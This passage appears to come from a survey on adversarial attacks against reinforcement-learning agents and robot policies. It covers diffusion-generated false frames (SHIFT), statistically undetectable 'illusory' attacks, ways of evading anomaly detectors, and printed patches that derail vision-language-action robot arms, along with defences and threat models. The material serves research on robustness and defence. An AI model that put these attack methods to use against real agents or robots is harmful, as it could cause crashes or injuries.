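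In a second experiment, Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. When she added between 3.1 and 20 to the value of every pixel, the robustly trained agents' performance collapsed, while the ordinary agent's hardly fell. If pixels ran from 0 to 255, as her other settings suggest, the smallest of these changes was about three times the limit used in the SA-DQN tests. She suggests that because gradient attacks mostly add fine-grained, high-frequency noise, training an agent to resist them may make it more sensitive to smooth, low-frequency changes across the whole picture.

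Korkmaz concluded that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones, and *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites her study as showing that certified adversarial training limits generalisation. Later tests by Xiaolin Sun's group had mixed results. In Pong with altered brightness and contrast, SA-DQN scored 11 and an ordinary agent scored -21. In Freeway, SA-DQN scored higher than the ordinary agent with blurred frames (27 to 18) but lower with frames tilted by one degree (21 to 26.6) or moved by one pixel (24 to 26). Neither kind of agent is more robust in general, and it is hard to predict from the result for one change how an agent will handle another.

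### Painting a different scene

These changes apply to the whole picture, so the Pong ball keeps its position relative to the paddles. SHIFT, the attack that Xiaolin Sun's group introduced in 2025, can move the ball. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Such a model can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it produces a new image like those it was trained on.

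The attacker first records normal play and trains the model to generate the next frame from the preceding four frames and actions. The generated frame looks real and fits what came before, but it does no harm on its own because it is close to the true next frame.

As the noise is being removed, the attacker adjusts the image at each of five steps so that the action the agent takes on seeing it is worth less in the true state. The corrected critic attack of 2020 had the same objective. In SHIFT, though, the diffusion model keeps pulling the image back towards plausible frames, so the change tends to be a missing pedestrian or an extra car instead of noise. The attacker also adjusts the image to reduce its reconstruction error under an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs normal frames but does this badly for unfamiliar ones.

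SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O builds each false frame on the true preceding frames. For example, when a car approaches a crossing, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and leaves the rest of the street unchanged. SHIFT-I builds on the false frames the agent has seen, so they form a consistent imaginary episode. The car's camera may show that the car has passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead.

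The attacker is assumed to have access to the agent's network, any defence the agent uses, and the true state at every step. The diffusion model doesn't depend on the agent, so one model per game is enough to attack many agents.

Xiaolin Sun's group tested five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN (Li and colleagues, 2024) train the network to withstand small perturbations. The other two use diffusion models to undo the attack. DMBP reconstructs the true state from the observations so far and passes it to the agent. DP-DQN generates a belief, a set of states the agent might really be in, and chooses its action pessimistically. The table shows average returns over ten episodes under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step.

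| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim (driving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | -21.0 / -21.0 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | -21.0 / -20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | -21.0 / -21.0 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | -20.8 / -21.0 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | -20.6 / -21.0 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | -14.0 / -20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

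In Pong, no defence saved the agent from SHIFT-I. The claim that SHIFT breaks every known defence and cuts rewards by more than half is too strong for Freeway, where SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN never fell below 57% of the ordinary agent's natural return. (The comparison gives no natural returns for the defended agents, so their exact losses are unknown.)

SHIFT-O did much less harm when it attacked only a quarter of the steps. The agent with DMBP still scored 31.0 in Freeway and 65.4 in the shooting game Doom, where an ordinary agent scored 75.4 without an attack. SHIFT-I stayed destructive at the same rate, reducing the DMBP agent's score in Doom to -256. The two rates aren't comparable, though, because SHIFT-O lets the agent see the true frame between attacks. Under SHIFT-I the agent sees only generated frames, which the attack stops steering on the other steps.

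### Does an attack have to change the meaning?

Xiaolin Sun's group argues that earlier defences looked strong because norm-bounded attacks barely change what an image depicts. Their best evidence comes from attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway.

| Attack | Score | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
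| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Increasing PGD's budget fifteenfold lowered the score by only one point. This makes sense for a defence that removes noise, because the denoiser can recover the cars if they are still in their true positions under the noise. It wouldn't move a car that the attacker has drawn in the wrong place, because that image has no noise to remove.

The argument is weaker for the other defences. An undefended DQN agent loses every point in Pong to noise that doesn't change what the picture shows. SA-DQN provably removed that weakness in the Pong episodes tested, but only for small perturbations.

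The comparison may also understate how well a norm-bounded attack can work against a denoiser. Ten steps of PGD took about 0.02 seconds, while generating one image with SHIFT's diffusion model took about 0.2 seconds. This suggests that PGD probably targeted only the agent's network, rather than the denoiser and network together. An attack that accounted for both might do more damage without changing the image's meaning.

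SHIFT mostly exploits the policy's trust in its observations, like the gridworld attacker who reported the wrong cell.

### Staying statistically normal

An agent could still become suspicious if its observations don't behave as they should. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, asked how much harm an attacker can do without giving the agent any statistical evidence of an attack. They measure detectability by how far the attack changes the probabilities of whole episodes as the agent sees them:

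$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, P_\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(\tau)}{P_\nu(\tau)}\right] \le \delta$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of observations and actions, $P$ gives its probability without an attack, and $P_\nu$ gives its probability under the attack $\nu$. The attacker minimises the agent's return while keeping this divergence below the limit $\delta$. If the divergence is zero, the agent can't do better than guess whether it is under attack, however much data it collects. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

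Franzmeyer and colleagues' simplest example lasts one step. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state has a different correct action. Suppose the correct action earns 2 in A and 0.5 in B, and the wrong one earns nothing. These rewards reproduce the returns they give. Without an attack, the agent earns 1 on average.

An attacker who always shows the wrong state reduces the agent's average return to 0. But over 300 episodes, the agent will see A about 200 times instead of the expected 100, which reveals the attack. A perfect illusory attacker shows B whenever the state is A, and shows A in half the cases where the state is B. The agent then sees A in a third of episodes, as it would without an attack. It acts correctly only when the state is B and the attacker reports it truthfully, which happens in a third of episodes, so its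 average return is 1/6. Staying undetectable makes the attack only slightly less damaging here.

The example works only if the agent can't see its rewards, because they would soon reveal that something was wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume throughout that it can't, and note that in many environments rewards are rare or come too late to serve as a warning.

For longer tasks, the attacker can use a simulator of the environment. The attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image, such as a pole leaning left instead of right, then simulates every later observation from that starting point using the agent's own actions. The agent balances the simulated pole while the real one falls. This attack needs an accurate simulator and complete control of the observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore also trained attackers with a limited budget, penalising any observation that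 didn't follow from the previous one.

They tested both kinds of attack against a detector that learns what normal episodes look like. It adds up small anomalies over time, and they tuned it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. Each cell shows the share of attacked episodes that the detector flagged, followed by the agent's return. The two learned attacks in the table had a budget of 0.2.

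| Task | Natural return | Ordinary learned adversary | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | -189 | 100% / -1,387 | 3.6% / -980 | 3.0% / -1,205 |
| CartPole | 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 100% / -1,644 | 0% / -241 | 2.9% / 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | 96% / -762 | 1.6% / -261 | 3.1% / 679 |

The detector almost always caught the ordinary adversary, but it flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal episodes, or less often. The illusory attacks usually did less damage, and in Hopper the perfect illusory attack left the agent with 71% of its return. Franzmeyer and colleagues set the limit for the learned attacks according to the detector's sensitivity in each task, so those attacks relied on knowledge of the detector.

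They also showed short clips of Pendulum and CartPole to ten university students who didn't know the purpose of the study. After watching a normal video, the students judged whether each clip showed the same system. They rejected 81% of clips with the ordinary adversary, 32% with the illusory attack and 34% with no attack. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the illusory attack and no attack. The CartPole clips were only ten frames long, so the students had little to base their judgements on.

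Anomaly detection still has some value. At the same budget of 0.2, the detector caught nearly every ordinary attack, while training against an adversary improved agents' performance under attack by only 8% on average and adding random noise to observations by only 15%. To evade the detector, an attacker must accept the limits of illusory attacks. But no improvement to the detector can expose a perfect illusory attack if it receives only observations that the attacker controls. The agent needs some information that the attacker can't falsify, so Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend protecting the hardware and the channels that carry observations.

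### Perturbations that change slowly

The usual budget lets an attacker push a sensor reading up at one step and down at the next. Natural disturbances rarely behave like this, since wind that blows from the west now will probably still do so a moment later. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore added a second limit, on how much the perturbation $p_t$ may change between steps:

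$$\|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar{\epsilon}$$

They usually set $\bar{\epsilon}$ to a fifth of $\epsilon$, so a full swing from $+\epsilon$ to $-\epsilon$ takes ten steps.

Limiting the attacker in both ways can't make the best possible attack stronger, but it can make a learned attack stronger, because the attacker has fewer possibilities to search and may find a good one sooner. A steady push to one side also upsets a walking robot's balance more than alternating pushes do. Liang and colleagues found that a robot trained with WocaR-RL stayed fairly stable under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under slowly changing ones.

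The GRAD defence keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round, it finds the mixture of existing agents and the mixture of existing attackers that do best against each other. It then trains a new attacker against the mixture of agents, and a new agent against the mixture of attackers so that the agent can't specialise in beating one opponent. It adds both to the collection.

Liang and colleagues compared GRAD with earlier defences in five MuJoCo tasks and trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent. They report that GRAD was more robust to both slowly changing and ordinary perturbations. Their proof that the method approaches an equilibrium covers only tasks with a fixed number of discrete actions, which excludes these five. According to Xiaolin Sun's group, GRAD takes more than 20 hours to train even in MuJoCo and would be impractical for agents that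 see images.

Slow change isn't always an advantage for the attacker. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, PA-AD reduced the score to 28.5 with the slow-change limit and to 29.0 without it, a difference well within the variation between episodes.

### Detecting and repairing false observations

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, look for traces of the attack in the agent's own network. Their detector uses the cost $J(s) = -\log \pi(a^*|s)$, where $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers on seeing $s$. It takes a small step $\eta$ along the sign of the gradient and compares the actual cost there with a straight-line prediction:

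$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\right]$$

The difference measures how sharply the cost curves. A gradient attack searches around one frame until it finds a point where a wrong action looks good, and it tends to end where the cost doesn't curve steeply downwards. Training adjusts the network to many frames at once, so normal frames are less likely to lie at such points. The detector records typical values of $\mathcal{L}$ during normal play and raises an alarm when a frame's value is too far from them. It needs only one gradient and two evaluations of the network per frame.

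Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector on six gradient-based attacks, with the alarm set to go off on 1% of normal frames, or about ten false alarms in an episode of 1,000 steps. They also designed attacks to evade the detector and report that it remained effective. That is a stronger test than most detectors get, but their reasoning applies only to observations produced by a search for adversarial perturbations. The frames in a perfect illusory attack are ordinary frames from the simulator, so inspecting them one at a time can't reveal the attack.

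SHIFT's frames contain traces of how they were made, but a detector has to be designed to find them. Xiaolin Sun's group trained a classifier to recognise images from a diffusion model. It caught about 98% of ordinary generated images in Pong but only 3% to 4% of SHIFT's, possibly because steering the images made them look less typical of the model. The classifier wasn't trained on SHIFT's images, but a defender who knew about the attack could add them to the training data. Two simpler detectors, which measure how much the picture changes from frame to frame, also missed SHIFT. They missed PGD at 1/255 and small rotations too, so evading them is only weak evidence that SHIFT is hard to detect.

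Another of the group's measures of realism, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, favours SHIFT because the attack used the same kind of autoencoder to make its frames look normal. SHIFT's frames had an error of about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for PGD at 1/255.

Repairing observations works well against perturbations that leave the scene intact. Under PGD, DMBP raised a PPO agent's score in Pong from -21 to 20.8. It also helped against Korkmaz's changes, although its diffusion model was trained only on clean frames. It raised a DQN agent's score from -21 to 20 on blurred frames and from -20 to 14.6 on frames tilted by one degree. When Xiaolin Sun's group added rotated and shifted frames to the diffusion model's training data, the agent also scored 20 on frames tilted by three degrees. None of these attacks was designed to counter the denoiser. SHIFT was tested with access to the defended agent,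 and SHIFT-I lowered the score of the PPO agent with DMBP to -20.

Memory helps only if it contains some true observations. DMBP uses the last four observations to work out the present state, which is useful against SHIFT-O at a low attack rate because many of those frames are accurate. Under SHIFT-I, all four are false and consistent with one another, so they support the deception. A longer memory of false frames wouldn't help. But the imaginary episode drifts away from the real one, so the agent could discover the attack from a single true observation, provided it arrives before the harm is done.

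## Could such attacks be carried out on real robots and vehicles?

Most of the attacks described so far ran entirely in software, where the experimenter could edit the agent's observations directly. On a physical robot, an observation begins as light, radio signals or the turning of a joint, and an attacker has to interfere with it somewhere on its way to the agent's neural network. An attacker who gets closer to the neural network can make finer changes, but also has more ways to make the robot fail without perturbing its observations at all.

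### From the scene to the network

| Where | Access needed | Possible change | What the same access allows anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Put an object where the camera will see it | A visible pattern on part of the image, seen from changing angles and in changing light | Block the robot's way, or hide the object it needs |
| Sensor | Touch the sensor, or send it light or radio signals | A mark on the lens, glare, a false position | Cover or blind the sensor |
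| Data link | Enter the network that connects the sensors to the computer | Any image the format can store, if it arrives in time | Often, send commands to the motors |
| Network input | Run code on the robot's computer | Any numbers at all | Replace the action, or the whole policy |

The first Atari attacks belong in the last row, because 8-bit storage would have erased changes of 0.001 per pixel. An attacker with that much access hardly needs adversarial perturbations. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that anyone who can change the frames stored in an agent's memory can ruin its play just by overwriting them. The attacker in that paper can therefore read the agent's memory but not change it.

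If a robot's camera images and motor commands travel over the same unprotected network, an intruder who can inject one can usually inject the other. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) to carry messages between their parts. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites exploitable weaknesses in ROS, as well as network attacks that disrupt a robot's localisation by injecting false data.

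Perturbing observations makes more sense for an attacker who controls only a sensor. For example, a camera with tampered firmware can send false images but can't command the motors. A robot might also check that every command comes from its own computer but not check its images. A false image could also be harder to trace, because the robot's logs would show that its own policy chose the action.

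The simulated walking robots in MuJoCo observe joint angles and velocities, which a real robot measures inside its own body. An object in the scene cannot change these readings by its appearance. The MuJoCo results therefore apply to an intruder on the data link or a faulty sensor, but not to someone holding a printed pattern near the robot.

An attacker who can reach only some of the sensors isn't necessarily at a disadvantage. In the paper that introduced STAR, Zhang and colleagues simulated a four-wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. When they spread the perturbation evenly over all the robot's measurements, it strayed a little but still reached the goal. When they concentrated the same total perturbation budget on the measurements of what lay in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. This example illustrates the effect in only one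 task, and the attacker had full access to the network.

Researchers have deceived the sensors of real vehicles without breaking into their software. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin led a yacht off course with fake GPS signals. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the opposite lane by putting small stickers on the road. These cases show that attacks at the first two points in the table are physically possible, but they don't show how a reinforcement-learning policy would respond, because neither vehicle used one.

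### Keeping up with the control cycle

A robot doesn't wait while an attacker computes. The perturbation has to be ready before the next observation reaches the network, which leaves the attacker at most

$$T_{max} = \frac{1}{\text{frame rate}} - \text{response time}$$

The response time is how long the agent takes to choose an action and carry it out. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, so a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds. The response time of the DQN agent that Tekgul and colleagues attacked in Pong left 16.3 milliseconds of that interval for the attack.

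They avoided the deadline by computing a universal perturbation in advance. This is a single fixed pattern that changes the agent's action on almost any frame. To find one, the attacker copies the agent's network, records one episode and keeps the frames in which the choice of action matters most. The attacker then tests the pattern on these frames one at a time. Whenever it fails to change the action, the attacker adds the smallest further change that works and trims the result to the allowed size. The attacker stops once the pattern works on 95% of the frames, or after a set number of rounds. During the game, the attacker only has to add the stored pattern to each frame.

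Tekgul and colleagues tried two versions. UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames in an observation, and UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. They compared these with FGSM and with OSFW, an earlier attack that averages the gradients from the first frames of each episode and reuses the result for the rest of the episode. The table shows the average scores of DQN agents at a perturbation budget of 0.01. The timings are for Pong.

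| Attack | Preparation | Computation during play | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 21 | 34 |
| FGSM | None | 1.3 ms per observation | -21 | 0 |
| OSFW | None | 5.3 s per episode | -20 | 2 |
| OSFW, prepared in advance | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | -21 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms | -21 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms | -19.8 | 4.0 |

FGSM is easily fast enough, but it has to alter frames already in the agent's memory, an objection Hussenot and colleagues had raised. The original OSFW would have to pause the game while it computed, or miss about 100 of the agent's decisions. The universal patterns have neither problem. Their perturbation budget is about two and a half steps of 8-bit brightness, so saving them as an ordinary image would largely preserve them.

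More elaborate attacks may be too slow. An Atari agent usually acts only on every fourth frame, or every 67 ms. Ten steps of PGD take about 20 ms and might fit in that time, but SHIFT takes about 200 ms per image and would not. This comparison is rough because the timings come from different computers. A learned adversary can be both strong and fast. It may take days to train, but during the attack it only has to run a small network once per step.

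An attacker has less time with simulated robots, at 7.9 ms per step in Walker2d and Humanoid. That was still more than enough time for FGSM (about 0.3 ms) or a stored pattern (about 0.03 ms). But the attacks on these PPO agents needed a perturbation budget of at least 0.2 to work well. Tekgul and colleagues think this is because the attacks targeted the critic's estimate of the state rather than the action.

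They also attacked SA-DQN agents, which had been trained to resist changes of up to 1/255. In Pong, the agent kept its score of 21 under every attack limited to changes of 0.01. When the limit was 0.02, or about five steps of brightness, UAP-O cut the score to -20.6. Someone who alters a real scene will rarely keep the changes this small, so a defence that works only against such small changes offers little protection against physical attacks.

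### Printed patches and a patterned ball

The attacker also computes a printed pattern in advance, and needs no access to the robot's software once the pattern is in place. Several recent experiments have used such patterns against vision-language-action (VLA) models. These are large networks that receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and output the movements of a robot arm. The attacks limit the size of the printed patch, but the pixels inside it may take any value.

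*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* was an early study of this kind. Its 2024 version describes patches that push the robot's actions as far as possible from its normal ones. Wang and colleagues object that this method assumes an attacker with recordings of the whole task. Their attacker sees only the first few dozen frames. It places the patch using the model's attention, which indicates the parts of the image the network relates to each word. It then adjusts the patch's pattern to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path.

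Wang and colleagues tested such an attack on a real robot arm with an overhead camera. They mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, facing the camera. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% when putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% when moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so drops this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

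Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, used a ball 6 centimetres across with a computed texture. They optimised the texture in a simulator, printed the ball and put it in the workspace of a real two-armed robot. Over five tasks, the average success rate of one model, RDT, fell from 43.2% to 17.6%, and that of another, Pi0, from 60.2% to 28.4%. (Their text says that success dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%. Those figures are the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot.)

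In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) made patches that look like ordinary pictures. They started from a harmless image and, as in SHIFT, steered a diffusion model while it removed noise, toward an image that makes the robot perform a chosen action. The printed patch stopped a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm resumed when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back.

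The fourth study, *When Robots Obey the Patch* by Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), tested whether a patch made for one model also works on others. The table gives success rates from all four groups, where "Simulator" means LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Study | Model attacked | Tested on | Success before | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, bottle | OpenVLA | Real arm | 72% | 12% |
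| Wang and colleagues, tiger | OpenVLA | Real arm | 58% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | RDT | Real two-armed robot | 43.2% | 17.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Pi0 | Real two-armed robot | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | Simulator | 76.5% | 0% |
| Han and colleagues | π0-FAST | Simulator | 85.5% | 0% |
| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-oft, one version for all tasks | Simulator | 98.25% | 5.75% |
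| Lu and colleagues | OpenVLA-oft, a version for each task group | Simulator | 97% | 43.5% |

All the models in the table learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from reward. Lu and colleagues note that some newer VLA models add reinforcement learning.

Han and colleagues and Lu and colleagues also report results under the heading "physical", but they measured these success rates in the simulator. They made the patches with a model that had learned from recordings of real robots. In Lu's tests, the first OpenVLA-oft model still succeeded 40.25% of the time against such a patch, which was much weaker than the patch made with a model trained in simulation.

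### Would any unfamiliar object do?

A robot may fail because something new is in view, regardless of what is printed on it. Han and colleagues tested for this in the simulator by using a comparable ordinary picture in place of the adversarial patch. OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of its attempts with no patch, 39.5% with the ordinary picture and 100% with the adversarial patch. The ordinary picture therefore accounts for 16 points of the 76.5-point increase in the failure rate, and the adversarial pattern for the other 60.5.

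The two groups that measured success on real robots report no such comparison, which matters most for the ball. Yang and colleagues also ran their 13 simulated tasks in a harder setting, with random lighting, different materials and irrelevant objects on the table. Averaged over the tasks, the harder setting without the ball lowered RDT's success rate from about 60% to 33% and Pi0's from about 77% to 36%. In the easier setting, the adversarial ball lowered them to 27% and 37%. These ordinary changes were about as harmful as the attack, so a plain ball might also have caused some of the drop in success on the real robot. But adding the adversarial ball to the harder setting lowered both models' success rates to about 2%.

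A patch also has to be in view. In tidy scenes, the ball lowered RDT's success by 32 points when all three cameras could see it, but by 16 when only one could. A ball with a radius of 5 centimetres did less harm than one with a radius of 3 centimetres, because it often extended beyond the edge of the image. Han's patches had only a modest effect when they covered 1% of the image or less, but 77% of attempts failed when they covered 2%, and 99% failed when they covered 5%.

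### What it takes to make a patch

Lack of access to the robot's software during the attack doesn't mean that the attacker can start from nothing. Wang and colleagues needed the model's attention maps and gradients. Yang's group needed only its outputs, but used a great many of them. They estimated the gradient by changing every value in the texture $P$ at once, each up or down at random by a small amount $c$, and running the robot with this texture and with its opposite:

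$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{L(P+c\Delta)-L(P-c\Delta)}{2c\,\Delta_i}$$

$L$ is the loss the attacker wants to reduce, and $\Delta_i$ is +1 or -1 for each value. This method takes two runs per update, whereas testing the texture's 49,152 values one at a time would take tens of thousands. But the estimate is very noisy, and Yang and colleagues repeated it 500 times for each combination of model and task. The optimisation took about a week on one high-end graphics processor.

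Han's group set a default of 204,800 queries for each patch made without gradients. A robot that chooses five actions per second would need more than 11 hours to process that many, and someone would probably notice. In practice, a "black-box" attacker therefore needs a private copy of the model to query, or something close to one. That is realistic for models like OpenVLA, which anyone can download, but less so for a company's unpublished policy.

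Time also limits the attack of Wang and colleagues, even though their attacker sees only the start of the task. Computing a patch from the first 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a fast processor. A simulated robot can wait that long, but a real one taking five actions per second would by then have used all or nearly all of the time allowed in three of the four groups of simulated tasks, and the patch would still need printing. The attack is therefore practical mainly against a robot that does the same job repeatedly.

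### Does the type of network matter?

To carry out these attacks, an attacker must be able to differentiate or query the agent's mapping from observations to actions. This is possible with convolutional networks, networks with memory and transformers. The Atari agents of 2017 were small convolutional networks and the VLA models are transformers, some with billions of parameters, but both fail when an attacker optimises their input to mislead them. Memory doesn't prevent the attack, though it means that a false observation can also affect later actions.

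It is much harder to say whether some architectures are more vulnerable than others. On the real robot, Pi0's success rate fell by more percentage points than RDT's (31.8 versus 25.6), but RDT lost a larger share of the tasks it had been able to do (59% versus 53%). The choice of attack can also reverse the ranking. In Han's tests with full access to the network, an older patch method made OpenVLA fail 99.8% of the time but π0-FAST only 58%, which would suggest that π0-FAST is more robust. Han's own method made both fail every time. When the attacker could only query the models, the same method succeeded more often against π0-FAST (100%) than against OpenVLA (86%).

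Architecture matters more when the attacker has to make the patch on a different model from the one being attacked. OpenVLA-oft is a retrained version of OpenVLA, and Lu and colleagues found that the two represent images in similar ways. A single linear map from one model's internal features predicted about 65% of the variation in the other's, so a patch that disturbs one is likely to disturb the other. When Han and colleagues tried Lu's method against π0-FAST, which has a different design, the robot failed in 26% of attempts, compared with 20.8% when they used an ordinary picture. Lu and colleagues report that their patches also have some effect on π0, a related model, and call this the hardest case they tried.

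The way a policy is trained may also matter. A model trained only to copy successful demonstrations gets few examples of recovering from mistakes, so a brief disturbance can lead it into situations its training didn't cover. An agent trained by reinforcement learning makes many mistakes during training and can learn to correct them, so it might cope better with a patch that is in view only some of the time. Testing this would require training the same network both ways and putting the same patch in front of both robots.

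## Does a failed test reveal a brittle policy or a danger?

An agent's failure under a perturbation shows that false observations can defeat it. The failure matters outside the laboratory if something there could produce such observations and the agent's mistakes would hurt someone or break something. A failure is threat-relevant if an attacker with realistic access could cause it and it does harm beyond lowering the agent's score. Researchers disagree about how many of the failures found so far are threat-relevant.

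### Random noise and a deliberate search

Sensors make errors even without an attacker, so it helps to know whether ordinary noise would cause the same failure. In their 2021 tests, Zhang and colleagues also added uniform random noise to the observations of the PPO agents they attacked, keeping it within the learned adversary's perturbation budget.

| Task | Natural return | Random noise | Learned adversary | Loss from noise | Loss from adversary |
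|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 34% | 80% |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 33% | 76% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | -660 | 23% | 109% |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | -872 | 7% | 115% |

In Ant, the adversary reduced the agent's return about 15 times as much as noise did. A gap this large predicts failure in deployment mainly where something searches for the agent's weak points. The ratio was only about 2.4 in Hopper, where noise alone reduced the return by a third. The agent observes 111 measurements in Ant and 11 in Hopper, and random errors in many measurements tend to cancel out, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Walker2d and HalfCheetah both have 17 measurements, yet their ratios were 2.3 and 4.8.

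Some noisy episodes must also have gone much worse than the average loss of 23%, because the standard deviation of HalfCheetah's return was 98 without noise and 1,378 with it.

In Walker2d and HalfCheetah, random noise did more damage than the critic attack, which lowered the returns only to 3,424 and 5,761. Without the noise results, an evaluator could easily have misread the critic attack's damage as evidence of a weakness to attackers.

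The comparison slightly favors the adversary, because uniform noise moves a measurement by half the budget on average, while the adversary can use all of it. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists a second random baseline, which moves values by the full budget in random directions. A badly calibrated sensor differs from both baselines because it errs in the same direction at every step, so its errors never cancel. Real faults probably do more harm than random noise and less than an adversary.

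Someone who expects only noise might also choose a different agent. Under random noise, SA-PPO scored higher than the ordinary agent in Walker2d (4,867 to 3,007) and Hopper (2,710 to 2,101), but lower in Ant (4,986 to 5,261) and much lower in HalfCheetah (3,619 to 5,486).

### Would an attacker bother?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what real attackers of image classifiers would gain from small perturbations. Nearly every defence they reviewed assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a convincing example of a real product whose attacker would have to keep the altered image indistinguishable from the original.

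The best-known example used to motivate this research is an attacker who makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it and crash. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over.

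The objection applies to agents too. Someone close enough to a walking robot to tamper with its joint sensors could push it over. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, adds that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore changes in lighting, noisy transmission, redundant sensors and the difficulty of gaining access. In the MuJoCo tests, for instance, the attacker could falsify every measurement, so the robot had no reliable reading to check the others against.

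Gilmer and colleagues also describe the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the classifier to make a mistake. It works on any classifier that sometimes errs, and it works better if a defence has raised the ordinary error rate. Defences can also worsen an agent's ordinary performance. In HalfCheetah, the SA-PPO agent's return without an attack was 49% lower than the ordinary agent's, more than twice the loss that random noise caused in the ordinary agent.

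Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this in a separate subsection. In his view, the number of inputs that cause errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, whether they work repeatedly, and whether they also fool other models. For example, the inputs FGSM produces are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible inputs, but an undefended classifier very probably misclassifies them. The Ant results fit his view well, since harmful perturbations were easy to find by searching even though they were hard to hit by chance.

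Goodfellow would decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison of classifiers that the paper reproduces, a robust model was worth its lower accuracy only if the attack occurred at least 7.1% of the time.

### Why the worst case may matter anyway

The expected damage from the optimal adversary is an upper limit on the expected damage from any noise, fault or attack within the perturbation set. An engineer can therefore use this limit without knowing how a sensor will fail. If the worst case is acceptable, the engineer doesn't need to estimate how likely each fault is. An unacceptable worst case shows that a disaster is possible, but not whether it will ever happen.

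In practice, the argument is weaker because tests use learned adversaries, which may miss the worst case. A broken sensor may also give readings far outside the budget.

In a steering attack, the attacker tries to choose the agent's actions, and the agent may play skilfully while carrying out the attacker's plan. One steering experiment on Atari agents used games in which successful control would have raised the agent's score. Lost score is therefore a poor measure of how much control an attacker has. However, these attackers could edit the frames the agent received at will, a kind of access that Gilmer and colleagues would question.

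In the essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave, who had led the study of the contorted blocker, made the broadest argument for taking such weaknesses seriously. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no machine-learning system that solves a non-trivial problem had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

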